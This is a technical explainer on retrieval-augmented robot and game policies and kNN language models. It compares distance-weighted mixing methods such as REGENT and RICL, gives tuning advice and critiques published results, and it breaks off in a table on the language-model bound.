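ResNets are convolutional image networks, and DINOv2 is a larger network trained on images without labels. Structural similarity compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of two images patch by patch. It equals 1 for identical images, so 1 minus the similarity can serve as a distance. This measure requires no training and suits games with simple, fixed graphics, but a four-pixel bullet hardly affects it, even when the bullet is about to end the game.

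Cosine distance compares the directions of two embeddings and ignores their lengths. When Sridhar and colleagues trained and tested REGENT with it, REGENT performed about as well as with Euclidean distance on three of the five unseen robot tasks, but significantly worse on the other two and on the unseen Atari games. They speculate that the length carries useful information.

#### When all distances look alike

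In high dimensions, the nearest memory may be hardly closer than the average one. If states have n independent coordinates, each normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the squared differences between two random states add up to about 2n, so the distance between them is about √(2n). This distance grows with n, but its standard deviation stays below 1 however large n is. With two coordinates and 10,000 random memories, the nearest memory to a typical state is about 0.02 away and the average one about 1.8. With 500 coordinates, the nearest is about 28 away and the average about 32. At λ = 0.1, w would then be 0.06 for the nearest memory and 0.04 for an average one, so it would hardly distinguish a good match from a random one.

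Real data is less extreme because its coordinates depend on each other. A camera image of a robot arm has thousands of pixels, but a few joint angles and object positions determine most of them. Irrelevant coordinates still increase distances, however. If a state vector contains 100 standardised coordinates of pure noise, a state that matches a memory in every other coordinate will still be about √200, or 14, away from it. At λ = 0.1, this reduces w to 0.24. A quick check is to divide each held-out state's distance to its nearest memory by its median distance to all memories. If the ratio is usually close to 1, the builder should drop coordinates or compress the embedding before choosing λ.

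#### When different situations look the same

An embedding can also place two different situations at almost the same point, such as a gripper approaching a cup and a gripper that has just released it. RICL computes its distance d from the overhead camera image alone, so d does not reflect the written instruction or a grasp visible only in the wrist camera image.

Adding more memories can't solve this, because the distance doesn't include the missing information. A builder can restrict the search to demonstrations of the right task, add the gripper's state to the distance, or compare short histories. Sridhar and colleagues measured the distance between sequences of states in the transformer version of the memory-consistent network. A sequence shows whether the gripper has just released the cup.

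### A comparison of retrieval methods

Adding information to the distance doesn't necessarily make the policy more successful. In October 2026, Liu and colleagues compared four ways of retrieving examples for a RICL model on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. They first trained the model on 20 tasks and then tested it on 25 others, such as opening a microwave or putting milk in a basket. The store held 20 demonstrations of each test task. For every decision, the model received four retrieved examples, chosen by one of these methods:

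- The image method used the distance between DINOv2 features, as in RICL.
- The image-and-state method added the distance between standardised robot states, which have eight coordinates.
- The policy-feature method used 2,048 numbers from the first transformer layer of the robot model itself, which had processed both the image and the state.
- The random method ignored the current situation.

Each method ran in the same 10 starting scenes for each task, or 250 runs in all.

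| Retrieval method | Success (percent) | 95 percent interval | Examples from the right task, expert states (percent) | Examples from the right task, on-policy states (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 40.0 | 27.2 to 54.0 | 87.2 | 51.8 |
| Image and state | 36.8 | 24.0 to 50.0 | 87.9 | 48.9 |
| Policy features | 40.4 | 28.4 to 52.8 | 83.1 | 38.7 |
| Random | 26.0 | 15.6 to 37.6 | 4.0 | 4.1 |

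The study doesn't show that any of the three similarity-based methods is better than the others. Policy features beat images by one run out of 250. Adding the robot's state lowered success by 3.2 percentage points, but the 95 percent interval for this difference runs from a loss of 13.2 points to a gain of 6.8.

Even the advantage over random retrieval is less certain than it looks. The image method was 14 points better, with a p-value of 0.0004 in a paired test. But that test treats the 250 runs as independent, although the 10 runs of each task have a lot in common. When Liu and colleagues resampled whole tasks instead, the image method's interval ran from −0.4 to 28.8 points. Only policy features had an interval entirely above zero, from 2.8 to 26.0. The resampled intervals are the relevant ones for judging how a method will do on new tasks.

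Retrieval quality on expert recordings did not predict success. Liu and colleagues also computed a score that is higher when the retrieved examples come from the right task and their next ten actions resemble the expert's. The three methods ranked in opposite orders by score and by success, with the image-and-state method scoring highest at 0.79 and policy features lowest at 0.73.

All three methods found the right task much less often in on-policy states, and the drop was largest for policy features. Testing retrieval only on held-out demonstrations will therefore overestimate its accuracy. However, the model succeeded in every run of the task of turning on a stove, even though the image method mostly retrieved demonstrations of turning on the stove and then putting a frying pan on it. The model also had successful runs on both bowl-and-cabinet tasks that retrieval regularly confused.

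Liu and colleagues kept a task only if the model had succeeded at least once in ten trial runs with image retrieval. This excluded any task the model could do only with another method, so the selection favours image retrieval. The study also had no condition without retrieved examples, so the model may have been able to achieve some or all of random retrieval's 26 percent without them.

Most importantly for constrained models, the comparison left out the mixing step, because its weight depends on DINOv2 distances and would have favoured the image method. The model could therefore ignore a bad example, whereas with mixing, an example from the wrong task would have determined the action if its distance was small. The choice of distance might therefore matter more with mixing than it did here.

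Their way of combining distances has to change before it can be used for mixing. For each query, they divided the image distances by their median over the store, did the same with the state distances, and added the two. This works for ranking examples. But if an unfamiliar image is twice as far from every stored image as usual, the median also doubles, so the rescaled distances stay the same and the memory weight w would not fall when it should. Dividing by a fixed median, computed once from held-out demonstrations, avoids this.

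### How to set the decay rate and the output limit

The memory-consistent network used λ = 0.1 and REGENT used λ = 10, but these values are not comparable because they apply to distances on different scales. The memory-consistent network uses distances between standardised observations. If a state differs from its nearest memory by 0.3 standard deviations in each of 40 coordinates, d is 1.9 and w is 0.83. REGENT divides distances by their 95th percentile before applying λ, so below the cap of 1, its λ is equivalent to a raw decay rate of 10 divided by that percentile. If the percentile were 5, the raw decay rate would be 2, 20 times that of the memory-consistent network.

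RICL also applies λ = 10 to the distance between DINOv2 features, and Sridhar and colleagues describe no rescaling. If these distances were typically 1 or more, w would be at most 0.00005 and the mixing would have almost no effect. Printing some distances before adopting RICL's setting would show whether this is the case.

For the memory-consistent network, Sridhar and colleagues tested λ = 0.1, 1, 10 and 100, each with codebooks of 2.5, 5 and 10 percent of the data. Values of 0.1 and 1 gave the best results for every codebook size. The next table shows the memory weights that these values produce.

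| d | λ = 0.1 | λ = 1 | λ = 10 | λ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.00005 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.00005 | practically 0 |
| 3 | 0.74 | 0.05 | practically 0 | practically 0 |

Unless most states lie within about 0.1 of a memory, λ = 10 and λ = 100 both amount to an ordinary network with clipped outputs. The sweep therefore shows that some influence from the memories helps, but not how much is best. Sridhar and colleagues describe 0.1 and 1 as middle values, but 0.1 was the lowest they tested, so a smaller value might have done better.

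A more informative search starts from the distances in the builder's own data:

1. Set aside whole demonstrations that contribute no memories.
2. Compute the distance from each of their states to its nearest memory, and note the median and the 95th percentile.
3. Choose a target weight w* for the median distance, and set λ = −ln(w*)/median.
4. Check that the model can still reproduce the expert's actions in these states.
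5. Repeat with a few other targets, such as 0.25, 0.75 and 0.9, and compare the policies in actual runs.

For example, if the median is 1.8 and the 95th percentile is 4.5, a target of 0.5 gives λ = 0.69/1.8, or about 0.39. The two published settings would give very different weights on the same data.

| Setting | λ for raw distances | w at the median | w at the 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
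| λ = 0.1, as in the memory-consistent network | 0.1 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| Target of 0.5 at the median | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| λ = 10 after division by the 95th percentile, as in REGENT | 2.2 | 0.02 | 0.00005 |

REGENT's setting gives the memories almost no weight in the median state of this example. Yet Sridhar and colleagues found that REGENT failed in unseen environments without the mixing. Perhaps most of its distances were far below the 95th percentile, which would happen if a game's demonstrations contained many nearly identical frames. This is another reason to look at the whole distribution of distances before copying a value.

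For the check in step 4, recall that the network can add at most (1 − w)L in either direction to the memory's contribution w·a. The model can therefore output the expert's action y only if

|y − w·a| ≤ (1 − w)·L

With w = 0.5, L = 1 and a stored action of 0.8, the model can output an expert action of 0.1 but not one of −0.2. If more than a few percent of held-out actions are out of reach like this, λ is too small or the codebook lacks important examples. These actions are worth inspecting individually, since they may all come from one phase of the task, such as closing the gripper.

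The held-out data can also suggest a first target for the memory's weight. Let A be the mean squared error of the nearest stored action in states close to the median distance, and B that of an ordinary network in the same states. If the two errors are uncorrelated, the weighted average with the lowest mean squared error gives the memory a weight of B/(A + B). With root-mean-square errors of 0.2 for the stored action and 0.3 for the network, that is 0.09/(0.04 + 0.09), or about 0.69. This weight optimises accuracy only on expert states, so a builder who worries more about rare large errors in on-policy states may want a higher one.

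Sridhar and colleagues tuned the memory-consistent network and reported the best score among all settings, each evaluated on 20 runs. On the pen task with human demonstrations, tuning raised the return from 3,285 to 3,405, a difference smaller than the reported spread of ±209. The best of a dozen noisy scores will usually overstate that setting's performance, so the chosen setting needs a fresh set of runs. Those runs should also record d. If the median distance in on-policy states is twice the held-out median, a target weight of 0.5 falls to 0.25 at the on-policy median.

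The output limit L should match the range of actions that the network may need. If a wrist joint's recorded commands all lie between −0.3 and 0.4, a builder can rescale that interval to run from −1 to 1 and keep L = 1, so that the network part can't exceed the recorded range. Standardising the actions instead would be a mistake with L = 1, because the network part couldn't produce actions more than one standard deviation from the mean, and about a third of normally distributed actions are that far out.

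### How to train the network part

Because training compares the mixed output with the expert's action, using squared error is equivalent to giving the network a different target for each example:

(f(x) − y)² = (1 − w)²·(L·σ(g(x)) − t)², where t = (y − w·a)/(1 − w)

The target t is the value that the network must return for the mixture to equal y. Suppose the stored action is 0.4 and the expert's action is 0.5. At w = 0.5, t is 0.6. At w = 0.9, t is 1.4, which the network cannot return if L = 1, but the factor (1 − w)² reduces the example's influence to a hundredth. A network trained without the mixing would learn to return 0.5 in both cases, and mixing its output with the memory afterwards would give 0.45 at w = 0.5 and 0.41 at w = 0.9. A builder therefore has to include the mixing during training, and retrain after changing λ or the codebook.

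Targets beyond the limit can push the raw output into the region where the clip gives no gradient, which is why Sridhar and colleagues switched the clip off for the first 100 steps. A parameter β controls the switch:

β = max(0, 1 − ⌊step/100⌋)

The function returns its input unchanged at β = 1 and clips it at β = 0. Rounding prevents β from taking values in between, so the clipping starts abruptly at training step 100. With 256 examples per training step, the network has by then processed the 5,000 human-recorded steps about five times, but less than 3 percent of a dataset with a million steps. Monitoring how many outputs are stuck at the limits would be sensible. A tanh is another option because its gradient never reaches zero, although the gradient is only 0.01 at g = 3.

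For discrete actions, the loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the mixture gives to the expert's action. Its effect depends on whether the retrieved action is right. If a one-hot retrieved action is wrong, the loss is

−log((1 − w)·S(y)) = −log(1 − w) − log S(y)

where S(y) is the network's probability for the expert's action. The first term doesn't depend on the network, so the network gets the same gradient as it would without mixing. If the retrieved action is right, the gradient is much smaller. At w = 0.9 and S(y) = 0.25, it is about 37 times smaller than without mixing. The network thus learns mostly from cases in which retrieval fails, which seems desirable.

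The loss is infinite if two demonstrations contain the same frame but different actions, as can happen at the start of a game, because w is then 1 and the correct action has probability 0. Capping w at, say, 0.999 prevents this.

#### Keeping a query away from its own demonstration

If a training state is also in the codebook, its nearest memory is itself. Then d = 0, w = 1 and the output equals the expert's action whatever the network returns, so the loss and gradient are zero. Storing all the training data and letting each state retrieve itself would therefore give the network no training signal.

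Excluding only the state itself during training isn't enough, because the model would train on much shorter distances and better matches than it will encounter when the policy runs. At 15 frames per second, an arm moving at 0.3 metres per second travels 2 centimetres between frames, so the previous frame is usually very close and contains almost the same action. When the policy runs, the codebook has no frames from the current run, and the nearest match may be 5 centimetres away.

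For the memory-consistent network, Sridhar and colleagues pair each training state with its closest memory, even when both come from the same demonstration. In the robot-hand tasks, each human demonstration has about 200 steps and contributes about 20 memories on average, so many training states will have a nearby memory from their own demonstration. A builder can easily exclude these memories during training, and can check the result by comparing the training distances with those from held-out demonstrations.

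The later systems do exclude them. REGENT chooses some demonstrations from each training environment as its retrieval set, and a state in that set retrieves only from the other demonstrations. Sridhar and colleagues compute the loss on 20 predictions at a time, one for the current state and one for each of the 19 retrieved states. For each prediction, d is the distance from its state to the retrieved state closest to the current one. That closest state has a d of 0, so its prediction contributes nothing to training. They stop after one pass through the data because further training made the model worse at learning from retrieved examples.

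RICL's training data has 20 demonstrations of each of 20 tasks. For each training state, RICL retrieves four neighbours from the other 19 demonstrations of the same task, which matches how the model works at run time. Unlike REGENT, RICL computes the loss only on the action for the current state.

Excluding near-copies also matters in systems without a mixing formula. *Retrieval-Augmented Decision Transformer* (Schmied, Paischer and colleagues, 2024) adds retrieved experience to a transformer that predicts actions from past states, actions and rewards. The system searches for stretches of experience that resemble the recent past, and each retrieved stretch also includes what happened next. If a training example retrieved itself, the network's input would therefore contain the action it has to predict. The network could learn to copy that action, and copying would fail in new situations.

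Schmied and colleagues warn that examples that are too similar may hinder learning, and they regularise retrieval during training. They also add a bonus to the similarity score for experience from the same task. When the agent runs, it can retrieve only its own earlier attempts at the current task, so the bonus goes instead to segments of attempts that earned a high total reward. A builder whose demonstrations vary in quality could use a similar bonus to choose which example to retrieve. The memory weight should still depend on the distance without the bonus, because a high reward doesn't make an example closer.

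## Results in imitation learning and robot control

The error bounds are tightest without a network, so the evidence for adding one has to come from experiments. The most informative experiments compare the combined policy with the network alone and with the memories alone.

### The memory-consistent network in simulation

Sridhar and colleagues ran most of their 2023 experiments on four simulated robot-hand tasks: turning a pen to a target orientation, hammering, opening a door and moving a ball. They had two datasets for each task, one of 25 human demonstrations and one of 5,000 runs by a well-trained policy. They also tested driving from camera images. They trained each method at least three times and ran each trained policy 20 times. The table gives the average return, where return is the total reward collected in a run. The memory-consistent network had the same settings for every task.

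| Task and data | Ordinary network | Nearest neighbour | VINN | Implicit BC | Memory-consistent network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pen, human | 1,845 | 1,982 | 1,490 | 2,586 | 3,285 |
| Hammer, human | −11 | −66 | −232 | −132 | 262 |
| Door, human | −53 | −25 | −39 | 361 | −5 |
| Ball, human | −5.2 | −4.7 | −4.7 | −0.1 | −4.7 |
| Pen, trained policy | 3,194 | 3,102 | 3,157 | not tested | 3,947 |
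| Hammer, trained policy | 13,710 | 10,069 | 10,551 | not tested | 16,027 |
| Door, trained policy | 2,798 | 2,716 | 2,760 | not tested | 3,033 |
| Ball, trained policy | 4,361 | 1,095 | 1,283 | not tested | 4,566 |
| Driving in a lane | 358 | 348 | 297 | not tested | 441 |
| Driving through a town | −497 | −458 | −315 | not tested | −511 |

The clearest result is on the pen task with 25 human demonstrations, where the memory-consistent network's return was 78 percent higher than the ordinary network's and 66 percent higher than nearest neighbour's. Neither the network nor the nearest-neighbour lookup therefore explains the result alone. The memory-consistent network also beat Implicit BC, which learns to score actions and executes the best-scoring one, by 27 percent. The paper's text gives 33 percent, which matches a version with tuned settings. With only 5 demonstrations, apparently also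 with tuned settings, the memory-consistent network reached a return of 2,169, more than the ordinary network did with 25.

The other three human datasets are weaker evidence because nearly every method failed on them. The memories raised the hammering return from −11 to 262, but on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the expert 100, that is only a rise from 2.0 to 4.1. No method scored above 0.4 on moving the ball. On the door, the memory-consistent network scored 1.7, compared with 14.2 for Implicit BC. Sridhar and colleagues note that opening the door usually takes repeated attempts at the handle, and they think Implicit BC and diffusion policies make retrying easier.

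A diffusion policy starts from random noise and refines it into an action over several steps. Adding memories to one raised its door score from 6.1 to 8.0 and its return on the human pen task from 2,021 to 2,188. The pen gain is 8 percent, far smaller than for the simple network. The version with memories also learns to predict the clean action at each step, while the ordinary one learns to predict the noise, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the memories.

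With 5,000 recorded runs per task, the memory-consistent network beat the ordinary one on all four tasks, by 5 to 24 percent. I would discount the hammering result, since the ordinary network's return on that task had a spread of ±2,002.

 An earlier published result for an ordinary network on the same data, 16,140, is also slightly higher than the memory-consistent network's 16,027.

That earlier result comes from D4RL, the benchmark that supplied the datasets. Sridhar and colleagues calculate their summary figures against D4RL's networks. This overstates the benefit of the memories, because those networks received unstandardised inputs. On the pen task with human data, D4RL's network achieved a return of only 1,122. The gain is 193 percent over that network, compared with 78 percent over the better-trained network in the table.

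In the driving simulator, the memories raised the return for staying in a lane by 23 percent but didn't help in the town, where VINN's average of ten neighbours did better than either network. In the appendix, on datasets that mix human demonstrations with runs by a policy trained to imitate them, the memories raised the pen return by 22 percent but made no difference to the returns for hammering (−233 with memories, −232 without) or the door (−59 for both). The paper's claim of a significant improvement "in every task" is therefore too strong.

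Sridhar and colleagues also tested a diffusion policy with and without memories in a simulated kitchen. They had 566 human demonstrations, in each of which the robot arm handles four objects, such as a kettle and a light switch. The ordinary policy already handled four objects in 99 percent of its runs, which left little room for improvement, and adding memories raised this to 100 percent. The share of runs that went on to a fifth object, which no single demonstration includes, rose from 2 to 8 percent.

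Sridhar and colleagues tested whether the memories help only by emphasising typical examples. They trained an ordinary network on data that repeated the same memories up to six times. Its return on the human pen task rose from 1,845 to 2,114, still far below the memory-constrained network's 3,285, so the way the memories enter the output matters.

It is less clear that the memory's weight has to depend on distance. No experiment tested a fixed weight, and a mixture of, say, 80 percent memory and 20 percent network might have done as well on the pen task. The formula also limits the size of errors in unfamiliar states, but the experiments measured returns instead.

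### Retrieve and Play, and REGENT

In *REGENT*, Sridhar and colleagues tested agents in games and robot tasks absent from the training data. The agent gets a few demonstrations of the new task but is not trained on them. Their simplest agent, Retrieve and Play, has no neural network. It finds the demonstrated state closest to the current one and repeats the action recorded there.

REGENT adds the transformer and the mixing formula. Sridhar and colleagues trained it on 14.5 million recorded steps from 145 environments: 45 robot-arm tasks, 9 tasks with other simulated bodies, 52 Atari games and 39 small worlds with written instructions. They held out five arm tasks, five Atari games and two simulated bodies. In the held-out Atari games, the simulator replaced the agent's chosen action with its previous one 5 percent of the time, so that an agent could not succeed just by replaying a whole recording.

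The main comparison is with JAT, an open reproduction of Gato, which is a single transformer that plays games and controls robots. The table gives average scores on a scale where random actions score 0 and the expert scores 1. All versions of JAT in the table were trained on the same data as REGENT.

| Agent | Average score on unseen tasks |
|---|---|
| JAT | 0.019 |
| JAT, after fine-tuning a small set of added weights on the demonstrations | 0.063 |
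| JAT, with retrieved examples in its input | 0.165 |
| Retrieve and Play | 0.473 |
| REGENT | 0.602 |
| REGENT, after fine-tuning on the demonstrations | 0.633 |

JAT is a weak baseline because it acts almost randomly in new environments. Even a version trained on five to ten times as much data scored only 0.04. Retrieve and Play is the relevant baseline, and it reached nearly four fifths of REGENT's score without any training.

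The network's contribution varied by task. With 100 demonstrations per task, REGENT averaged 0.83 across the five arm tasks and Retrieve and Play averaged 0.67. Half of that difference came from...

two tasks, picking an object from a bin and closing a box. On the bin task alone, REGENT scored 0.67 and Retrieve and Play 0.33, though with 25 demonstrations they were about equal. The network added less in Atari games. With the most demonstrations, REGENT scored 0.86 on Ms. Pac-Man, 0.25 on Pong and 0.09 on Alien, compared with 0.82, 0.18 and 0.05 for Retrieve and Play.

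A second set of experiments used ProcGen, a collection of games with automatically generated levels. The main comparison is with the multi-trajectory transformer (MTT), which receives whole demonstrations as input. The table gives returns in four unseen games, with four demonstrations per game.

| Game | MTT | Retrieve and Play | REGENT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ninja | 4.1 | 5.5 | 7.5 |
| Climber | 1.9 | 4.0 | 6.0 |
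| Plunder | 2.5 | 8.3 | 12.3 |
| Jumper | 4.7 | 4.0 | 5.4 |

REGENT led in all four games with about a third of MTT's parameters, but the comparison isn't quite fair. Sridhar and colleagues took MTT's results from an earlier paper, in which each run stopped after 200 steps because whole demonstrations made the input so long. They acknowledge that this limit probably explains MTT's near-random results in some of the games.

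The averages in the first table leave out four of the twelve held-out environments, in which REGENT did badly. Two are the Atari games Space Invaders and Star Gunner, where runs last about ten times as long as in Pong and every method struggled. The other two require controlling a new body, a two-legged runner called HalfCheetah and a one-legged hopper. On these, Retrieve and Play averaged 0.164 and REGENT 0.008, so adding the network made the policy worse than using the retrieved actions alone.

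REGENT's settings may explain this, because they barely constrain the network even near a stored example. A network that has never controlled a hopper can therefore easily override a good retrieved action. Fine-tuning on 100 demonstrations raised REGENT's score to 0.34 on the runner, well above Retrieve and Play's 0.10, but only to 0.12 on the hopper, where Retrieve and Play scored 0.25.

### RICL on a real robot arm

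For RICL, Sridhar and colleagues started from π0-FAST-DROID, a vision-language-action model trained on many recordings from the same type of robot arm. They trained it further on 400 demonstrations of 20 simple tasks, with retrieved examples in its input and the mixing formula at its output. Without changing its weights again, they then tested it on eight new tasks, including putting a toy ball in a tray, dragging a squeegee, pushing down a toaster lever and opening the lower door of a shelf. Two of the eight tasks took place at a kitchen sink, away from the table used in training.

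For each task, the model could retrieve from 20 demonstrations, and Sridhar and colleagues ran it 10 times with the objects in random positions. It completed 25 of 80 runs (31.25 percent), whereas the original model completed 2 (2.5 percent). Retrieval also raised the share of runs that reached at least an early stage of the task, such as approaching the right object, from 21.25 to 83.75 percent, but the robot often failed to finish.

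Ten runs leave the success rate on any single task very uncertain. If the robot succeeds in 3 of 10, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 7 to 65 percent, and even after 10 failures the true rate could be as high as 31 percent. The pooled rates are more precise, with intervals of about 22 to 42 percent for RICL and 1 to 9 percent for the original model if the runs were independent. But runs of the same task have a lot in common, so these intervals are little help in predicting how RICL would do on eight other tasks.

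The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of retrieval, because only RICL had trained on the 400 demonstrations from the same laboratory. A fairer baseline would be the original model trained on those demonstrations without retrieval. Still, the extra training doesn't seem to explain the whole difference, because RICL began to fail in the same ways as the original model when it had only 5 demonstrations to retrieve from.

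Sridhar and colleagues tried Retrieve and Play, which replays the nearest example's action, on the three simplest tasks and dropped it from the others because its success rate was low. It worked much better in *REGENT*'s simulated tasks. A likely reason for the difference is that RICL chooses the nearest example by its overhead image, and moving an object a few centimetres can make a grasp miss while barely changing that image.

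Fine-tuning on the 20 demonstrations of each task raised the original model's success rate to 31.67 percent and RICL's to 61.67 percent, a difference of 30 points with an interval of roughly 13 to 47. These rates correspond to 19 and 37 successes in 60 runs, which fits six tasks, since the fine-tuned models were not run at the sink. Sridhar and colleagues also describe RICL without fine-tuning as comparable to the fine-tuned original model, but they tested the former on eight tasks and the latter on six.

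A run with RICL took about a third longer than one with the original model, although its input was four times as long. RICL failed when the camera position or the scene changed a lot, and it could not learn motions far from those the original model had learned, such as a tennis forehand.

### Retrieving motions from another body

Demonstrations on a robot are slow to collect. Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieve, Don't Retrain*, instead retrieve motions from a body that is easier to record, such as a human hand. They train a policy once on pairs of demonstrations, one from the robot and one from the other body, and then freeze it. A user can then add a task just by adding recordings from the other body to the retrieval store.

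At each decision, the policy receives the retrieved motion as input and also adds a learned correction to it:

action = retrieved action + correction

Unlike in distance-weighted mixing, the retrieved action always has full weight, and a correction of zero leaves it unchanged. But nothing limits the size of the correction, so the formula does not bound the output, even close to a stored example.

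In a simulated test, a triangular tool had to push a T-shaped block to a target angle. The training pairs covered only angles of −45 and +45 degrees, and the store contained demonstrations with a round tool at many angles. At seven unseen angles, the retrieval policy succeeded in 34.9 percent of runs. Replaying the nearest round-tool motion succeeded in 16.9 percent. An ordinary policy without retrieval succeeded in 6.0 percent, or 19.1 percent when trained on the demonstrations from both tools.

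Replay was much harder to beat in a simulation with two-armed robots. On five unseen tasks, the full system succeeded in 31.5 percent of runs, replay alone in 26.0 percent, and an ordinary policy without retrieval in 4.0 percent. The rates reported for individual tasks change in steps of 2.5 percentage points, which suggests 40 runs per task. If so, the confidence interval for the difference between the full system and replay runs from about −3 to 14 points, so the learned correction may have added nothing.

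Park and colleagues also trained a real robot on 25 paired demonstrations of opening a cabinet. They then added 10 recordings of a human hand for each of two new tasks, putting a bottle in a box and closing the cabinet. With retrieval, the robot succeeded in 8 of 10 runs on the bottle task and 3 of 10 on the closing task. Without retrieval, it kept repeating the cabinet-opening motion and succeeded in 1 of 10 runs on the bottle task and none of 10 on the closing task. Retrieval clearly helped with the bottle, but the difference on the closing task could easily be chance.

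Park and colleagues report that the correction formula becomes less reliable when the retrieved motion is much faster or slower than the robot's, because errors can build up over a long stretch of motion.

### Mixing the output or only supplying examples

A policy can take a retrieved action as a network input, where the trained weights determine its effect, or apply it at the output through a fixed formula. Only the fixed formula bounds the policy's output. The systems tested so far combine these two methods in different ways.

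| System | Retrieved examples in the input | Retrieved action in the output |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieve and Play | No network | Always, unchanged |
| Memory-consistent network | No | Weighted by distance |
| REGENT | Yes | Weighted by distance |
| RICL | Yes | Weighted by distance |
| Park and colleagues | Yes | In full, plus a correction |
| Macesanu and colleagues | Yes | No |
| Liu and colleagues | Yes | No |

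In *REGENT*, Sridhar and colleagues state that the mixing is key and that without it the agent performs like a random agent in unseen environments. But Macesanu and colleagues' system, which supplies examples only as input, succeeded almost four times as often as a fine-tuned model without retrieval. When Liu and colleagues removed the mixing from a RICL model, it still completed 40 percent of its runs on new tasks.

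*REGENT* makes this claim in a single sentence without scores, and doesn't specify whether Sridhar and colleagues trained a new agent without the mixing or only switched the mixing off in the finished one. The difference matters because a network trained with the mixing learns to complement the retrieved action, so its output alone may be poor even if the same network could have learned to act well from the examples in its input.

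Another result in *REGENT* makes the second reading more plausible. JAT had never trained with retrieved examples, but it improved when Sridhar and colleagues put them in its input. With 100 demonstrations per task, its average score on the five arm tasks rose from 0.03 to 0.36. A similar transformer that had trained on retrieved examples would probably be able to make some use of them too. However, the examples hardly helped JAT in Atari games, where its scores stayed at 0.02 or below.

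That contrast suggests how both sides could be right. The arm tasks share a robot and a set of commands, so a network trained on 45 of them can already roughly control the arm, and the examples only need to show what to do. A new Atari game has unfamiliar graphics, and the same button may do something else, so earlier training helps little and most of the performance comes from copying the action in the nearest example. Large robot models are closer to the arm case, since their new tasks usually involve a familiar arm. This would explain why context alone is enough for them, but no experiment has tested the explanation directly.

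RICL uses both channels, and Sridhar and colleagues never tested it with one switched off, so its results don't show how much each contributed. One observation suggests that the mixing did little. In all 20 demonstrations of moving a plate, the gripper dipped into the plate's hollows, but in some runs the robot closed its gripper and pushed the plate from the side. A memory weight w above 0.5 makes the retrieved token the most probable one, so w was probably low during at least part of those runs, and the examples in the input, together with the model's earlier training, probably produced most of the motion.

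Park and colleagues ran the closest thing to a direct test. In the block-pushing task, they varied how their policy uses retrieved motions and whether it learns to predict the next camera image along with the action. The table gives success rates at the unseen angles.

| Use of the retrieved motion | Predicts actions only (percent) | Also predicts the next image (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3 | 6.0 |
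| In the input only | 26.3 | 27.4 |
| In the input and added to the output | 27.4 | 34.9 |

Most of the gain came from adding the retrieved motion to the input. Adding it to the output as well made almost no difference for a policy that predicts only actions, but raised success by 7.5 points for one that also predicts images. If each success rate comes from 350 runs, as the spacing of the reported rates suggests, the confidence interval for that increase is roughly 1 to 14 points, not counting variation between training runs. The result is also for a correction added to the full retrieved action, and distance-weighted mixing might do better or worse.

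The missing experiment would train four versions of one policy, with and without retrieved examples in the input and with and without distance-weighted mixing at the output. All four should start from the same weights and train on the same data, and the versions that use retrieval should share one store and one distance measure. Each version needs its own training, because switching off the input examples or the output mixing afterwards would test a network never trained without them. A fifth version with a fixed memory weight would show whether varying the weight with distance matters. Running the comparison once with a large pretrained robot model and once with a network trained from scratch would test the explanation above.

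The experiment would need about 350 runs per version, preferably spread over many tasks, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an improvement from 30 to 40 percent. That is feasible in simulation but slow on a real robot. The experimenters should also record w at every decision, because if w stays close to 0, the comparison barely tests the mixing.

Until someone runs that experiment, anyone building on a large pretrained robot model has good reason to put retrieved examples in the input, but less reason to expect mixing to increase successes. Mixing can also be justified by the bound it puts on the output, but this requires settings that give the memories substantial weight. In either case, Retrieve and Play is worth running first because it takes no training and, in several of these experiments, accounted for most of the full system's success.

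## Mixing retrieved examples into language model predictions

Researchers had mixed text tokens several years before RICL did the same with the tokens that encode a robot's motion. Given a text, a language model assigns each token (a word or a piece of one) in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The nearest-neighbour language model, or kNN-LM, mixes these probabilities with ones derived from stored text. The original version gives the probabilities from stored text a fixed weight, however far the nearest stored example is from the input.

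### From stored text to a prediction

Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization through Memorization*, took a trained language model and left its weights unchanged. Their method has four steps:

1. Run the model over a collection of text, which can be its own training data. At every position, store the hidden state, a list of 1,024 numbers that the network computes from the preceding text, together with the token that came next.
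2. For a new context, compute the hidden state in the same way and find the k stored states closest to it. Khandelwal and colleagues used k = 1,024.
3. Weight each neighbour in proportion to e^(−d), where d is the squared distance, and add up the weights of neighbours with the same next token. This gives the memory's distribution, p_mem.
4. Mix it with the network's own distribution, p_net:

p(y) = r·p_mem(y) + (1 − r)·p_net(y)

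Here r is the retrieval share, which most papers call λ.

For example, suppose the context is "The treaty was signed in" and k is 3. The neighbours continue with "Paris", "Vienna" and "Paris", at squared distances of 1, 2 and 3. The values of e^(−d) are 0.368, 0.135 and 0.050. Dividing them by their sum gives weights of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. With r = 0.25, the mixture is as follows.

| Next token | Memory | Network | Mixture |
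|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.755 | 0.200 | 0.339 |
| Vienna | 0.245 | 0.300 | 0.286 |
| All others together | 0 | 0.500 | 0.375 |

Retrieval has moved "Paris" ahead of "Vienna". As in VINN's average, the weights depend only on the differences between distances. With a fixed r, the memory therefore has as much influence when the context is unlike anything in the store as when it matches a stored sentence almost word for word.

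### What a fixed share bounds

Since p_mem(y) can't be negative, p(y) is always at least (1 − r)·p_net(y). A language model's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so

−ln p(y) ≤ −ln p_net(y) − ln(1 − r)

At r = 0.25, mixing can add at most 0.29 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms) to the network's loss on any token, even if every neighbour is irrelevant. Researchers usually report perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss. A perplexity of 20 is equivalent to choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Mixing can multiply perplexity by at most 1/(1 − r), or 1.33 at r = 0.25.

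The same inequality limits how much retrieval can correct. If the network gives a wrong token a probability of 0.8, that token keeps at least 0.6 in the mixture. The right token can reach at most 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.40, even if all 1,024 neighbours have it as their next token, so a program that always picks the most probable token will still pick the wrong one.

| Retrieval share r | Largest increase in loss (nats) | Largest factor on perplexity | Least probability left to a wrong token that the network gives 0.8 |
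|---|---|---|---|
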